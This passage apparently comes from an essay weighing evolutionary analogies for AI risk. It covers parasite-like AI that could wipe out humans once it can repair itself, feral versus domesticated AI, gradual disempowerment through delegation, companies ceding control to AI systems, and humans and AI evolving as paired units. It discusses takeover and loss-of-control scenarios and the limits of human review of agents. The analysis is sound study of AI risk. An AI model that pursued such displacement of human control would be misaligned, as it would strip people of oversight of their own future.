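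The comparison with parasites works best if AI needs humans. A parasite that can live in only one species usually dies out if it kills every host, but one that can live elsewhere may survive. The chytrid fungus has driven dozens of amphibian species to extinction, partly because it can survive on other species. Similarly, in Lo and Zhao's model, AI that relies entirely on humans for repair cannot wipe them out, but AI that can repair itself sometimes does.

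Boudry himself mentions an important exception, which is that early humans drove several species of large animals to extinction. He describes this as a contest between a uniquely intelligent species and some large, dumb animals, and says that feral AI would have to compete with benign, domesticated AI as well as with people. His answer is reasonable as long as the domesticated AI is about as capable as the feral AI and stays on our side. People and domesticated AI would probably also have far more computing power. But people would then depend on AI for their safety, which could itself reduce their control.

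### Displacement without selfish AI

Humans could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. According to Lo and Zhao's summary, the 2025 paper Gradual Disempowerment, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how increasing reliance on AI may gradually erode human influence. The AI systems would not need to be selfish or reproduce by themselves, because the competitive pressure to delegate that Hendrycks describes would be enough to cause this loss of influence.

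*Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) describes how this might happen inside AI companies. Estep points out that these companies already do for their AI systems what instrumental convergence predicts the systems would do for themselves. They guard the weights, buy more chips and train better versions, increasingly with AI's help.

Estep compares the process to a car with two sets of controls, one for a human and one for an automatic system. At first the human does all the driving, and the system learns from what the human does. It gradually takes over until the human's controls no longer work. In the actual process, humans can lose control without anyone deciding to take it away. Estep's main evidence is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The company's engineers now mostly direct and review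 the work.

This shows how fast people can hand over work, but writing code is different from deciding what to build. The engineers could still reject Claude's code, at least while they were able to judge it. Reviewing gets harder as the work grows. Someone who can check 50 decisions a day can review all of an agent's decisions if it makes 50 a day, but only 1% if it makes 5,000. A company could hire more reviewers or slow the agent down, but either would cost it money while its competitors moved ahead.

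Estep doubts that natural selection is a strong force on AI, partly because AI systems lack a regular source of new variation and do not live and die in generations as organisms do. But the argument for gradual displacement does not depend on selection among AI systems, because selection can also act on companies. Companies can vary in how much they delegate to AI, copy the practices of successful rivals, and go bankrupt.

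Estep's proposed remedies are more doubtful. One is to help the major AI systems merge into a single global system. This would end the competition between them, but it would also leave people with no other system to turn to if that one went wrong.

### Joint lineages of humans and AI

Humans and AI might also evolve together as a single unit. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey compares this to the origin of complex cells, when two kinds of microbe joined and began to reproduce as one.

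Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, says surprisingly little would be needed for natural selection to act on humans and AI devices as pairs. Suppose a law made everyone carry an AI device and required parents to copy what their devices had learned onto their children's. The pairs would then differ, pass on their differences and have different numbers of children, so selection could act on them even though the devices could not reproduce by themselves.

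Rainey illustrates this with an experiment on red and green bacteria. Researchers grew mixtures of the two in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, they used half the mixtures to start the next 60 and discarded the rest. When they chose the mixtures at random, the faster-growing green bacteria took over all of them within 35 rounds. When they chose those closest to an equal mix, which looked yellow, both kinds survived. Selection on a partnership can therefore overcome selection on its parts, at least while someone outside keeps imposing that selection.

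Biological selection on such pairs would be very slow because human generations are long. AI would have changed radically long before a small advantage could spread.

Businesses could change much faster. Most do not reproduce, but *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) suggests that AI could make them do so. If a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions were in a portable AI system, people could copy it to a new place, where it would recruit new staff. Competition would favour the combinations of business and AI that produced the most successful copies. Companies would probably select, train or keep employees according to how well they followed the AI system's routines.

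Rainey calls his analysis of humans and AI speculative, but it shows that partnership need not leave humans in charge. When the two microbes joined, one gave rise to the cell's nucleus and the other became the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy but have lost most of their genes and depend on the nucleus for control. Mitochondria are extremely numerous, so they have done well by a count of copies. Humans in a similar position could be healthy and plentiful and still have lost control of their future. Lo and Zhao's model would classify that as successful coexistence because it measures only the number of humans.
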